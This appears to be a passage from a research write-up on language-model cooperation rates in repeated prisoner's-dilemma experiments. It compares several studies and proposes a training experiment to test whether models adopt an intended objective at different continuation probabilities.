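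GPT-4o's neutral score in Backmann and colleagues' study shows how much a cooperation rate can depend on the setting. Half of the model's partners always cooperated, and it cooperated with them at most about 40% of the time, even assuming it never cooperated with defectors. In Lu and colleagues' sequential dilemmas, it cooperated 98% of the time after a partner cooperated. Backmann and colleagues used a business scenario, simultaneous moves and a memory of recent rounds, and any of these differences may have contributed to the lower rate.

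### Which cells still need a known objective

None of these studies ran models with trained objectives at several stated values of δ. Pal and colleagues varied the stopping chance and announced the last round in other experiments, but used the nine sentences only with the "several rounds" prompt. Tennant and colleagues give neither a continuation probability nor a last round in the prompts they present, and Backmann and colleagues say only that the process repeats each month in their privacy prompt. Lu and colleagues' sequential dilemmas resemble a known last round, but do not test whether a model cooperates earlier to gain future rewards.

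The evidence on how models with a known objective behave at different values of δ comes from the prompted models in the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros. A fuller check would involve training three models, one to maximize its own expected total over the match, another to also give its partner's points a weight of 0.2, and a third to follow the rule against defecting on a cooperator. The training examples would need to cover many payoffs and values of δ, use shuffled labels, and leave out the cells used in the test.

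Against a disclosed Grim partner with the usual payoffs, the trained models should then continue to cooperate after a cooperative first round as follows:

| Trained objective | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | Yes | No | No |
| **Own points plus 0.2 times the partner's** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Rule against defecting on a cooperator** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the model trained on its own points cooperated at δ = 0.10 even though it could calculate the expected points correctly, its training had probably not given it the intended objective.
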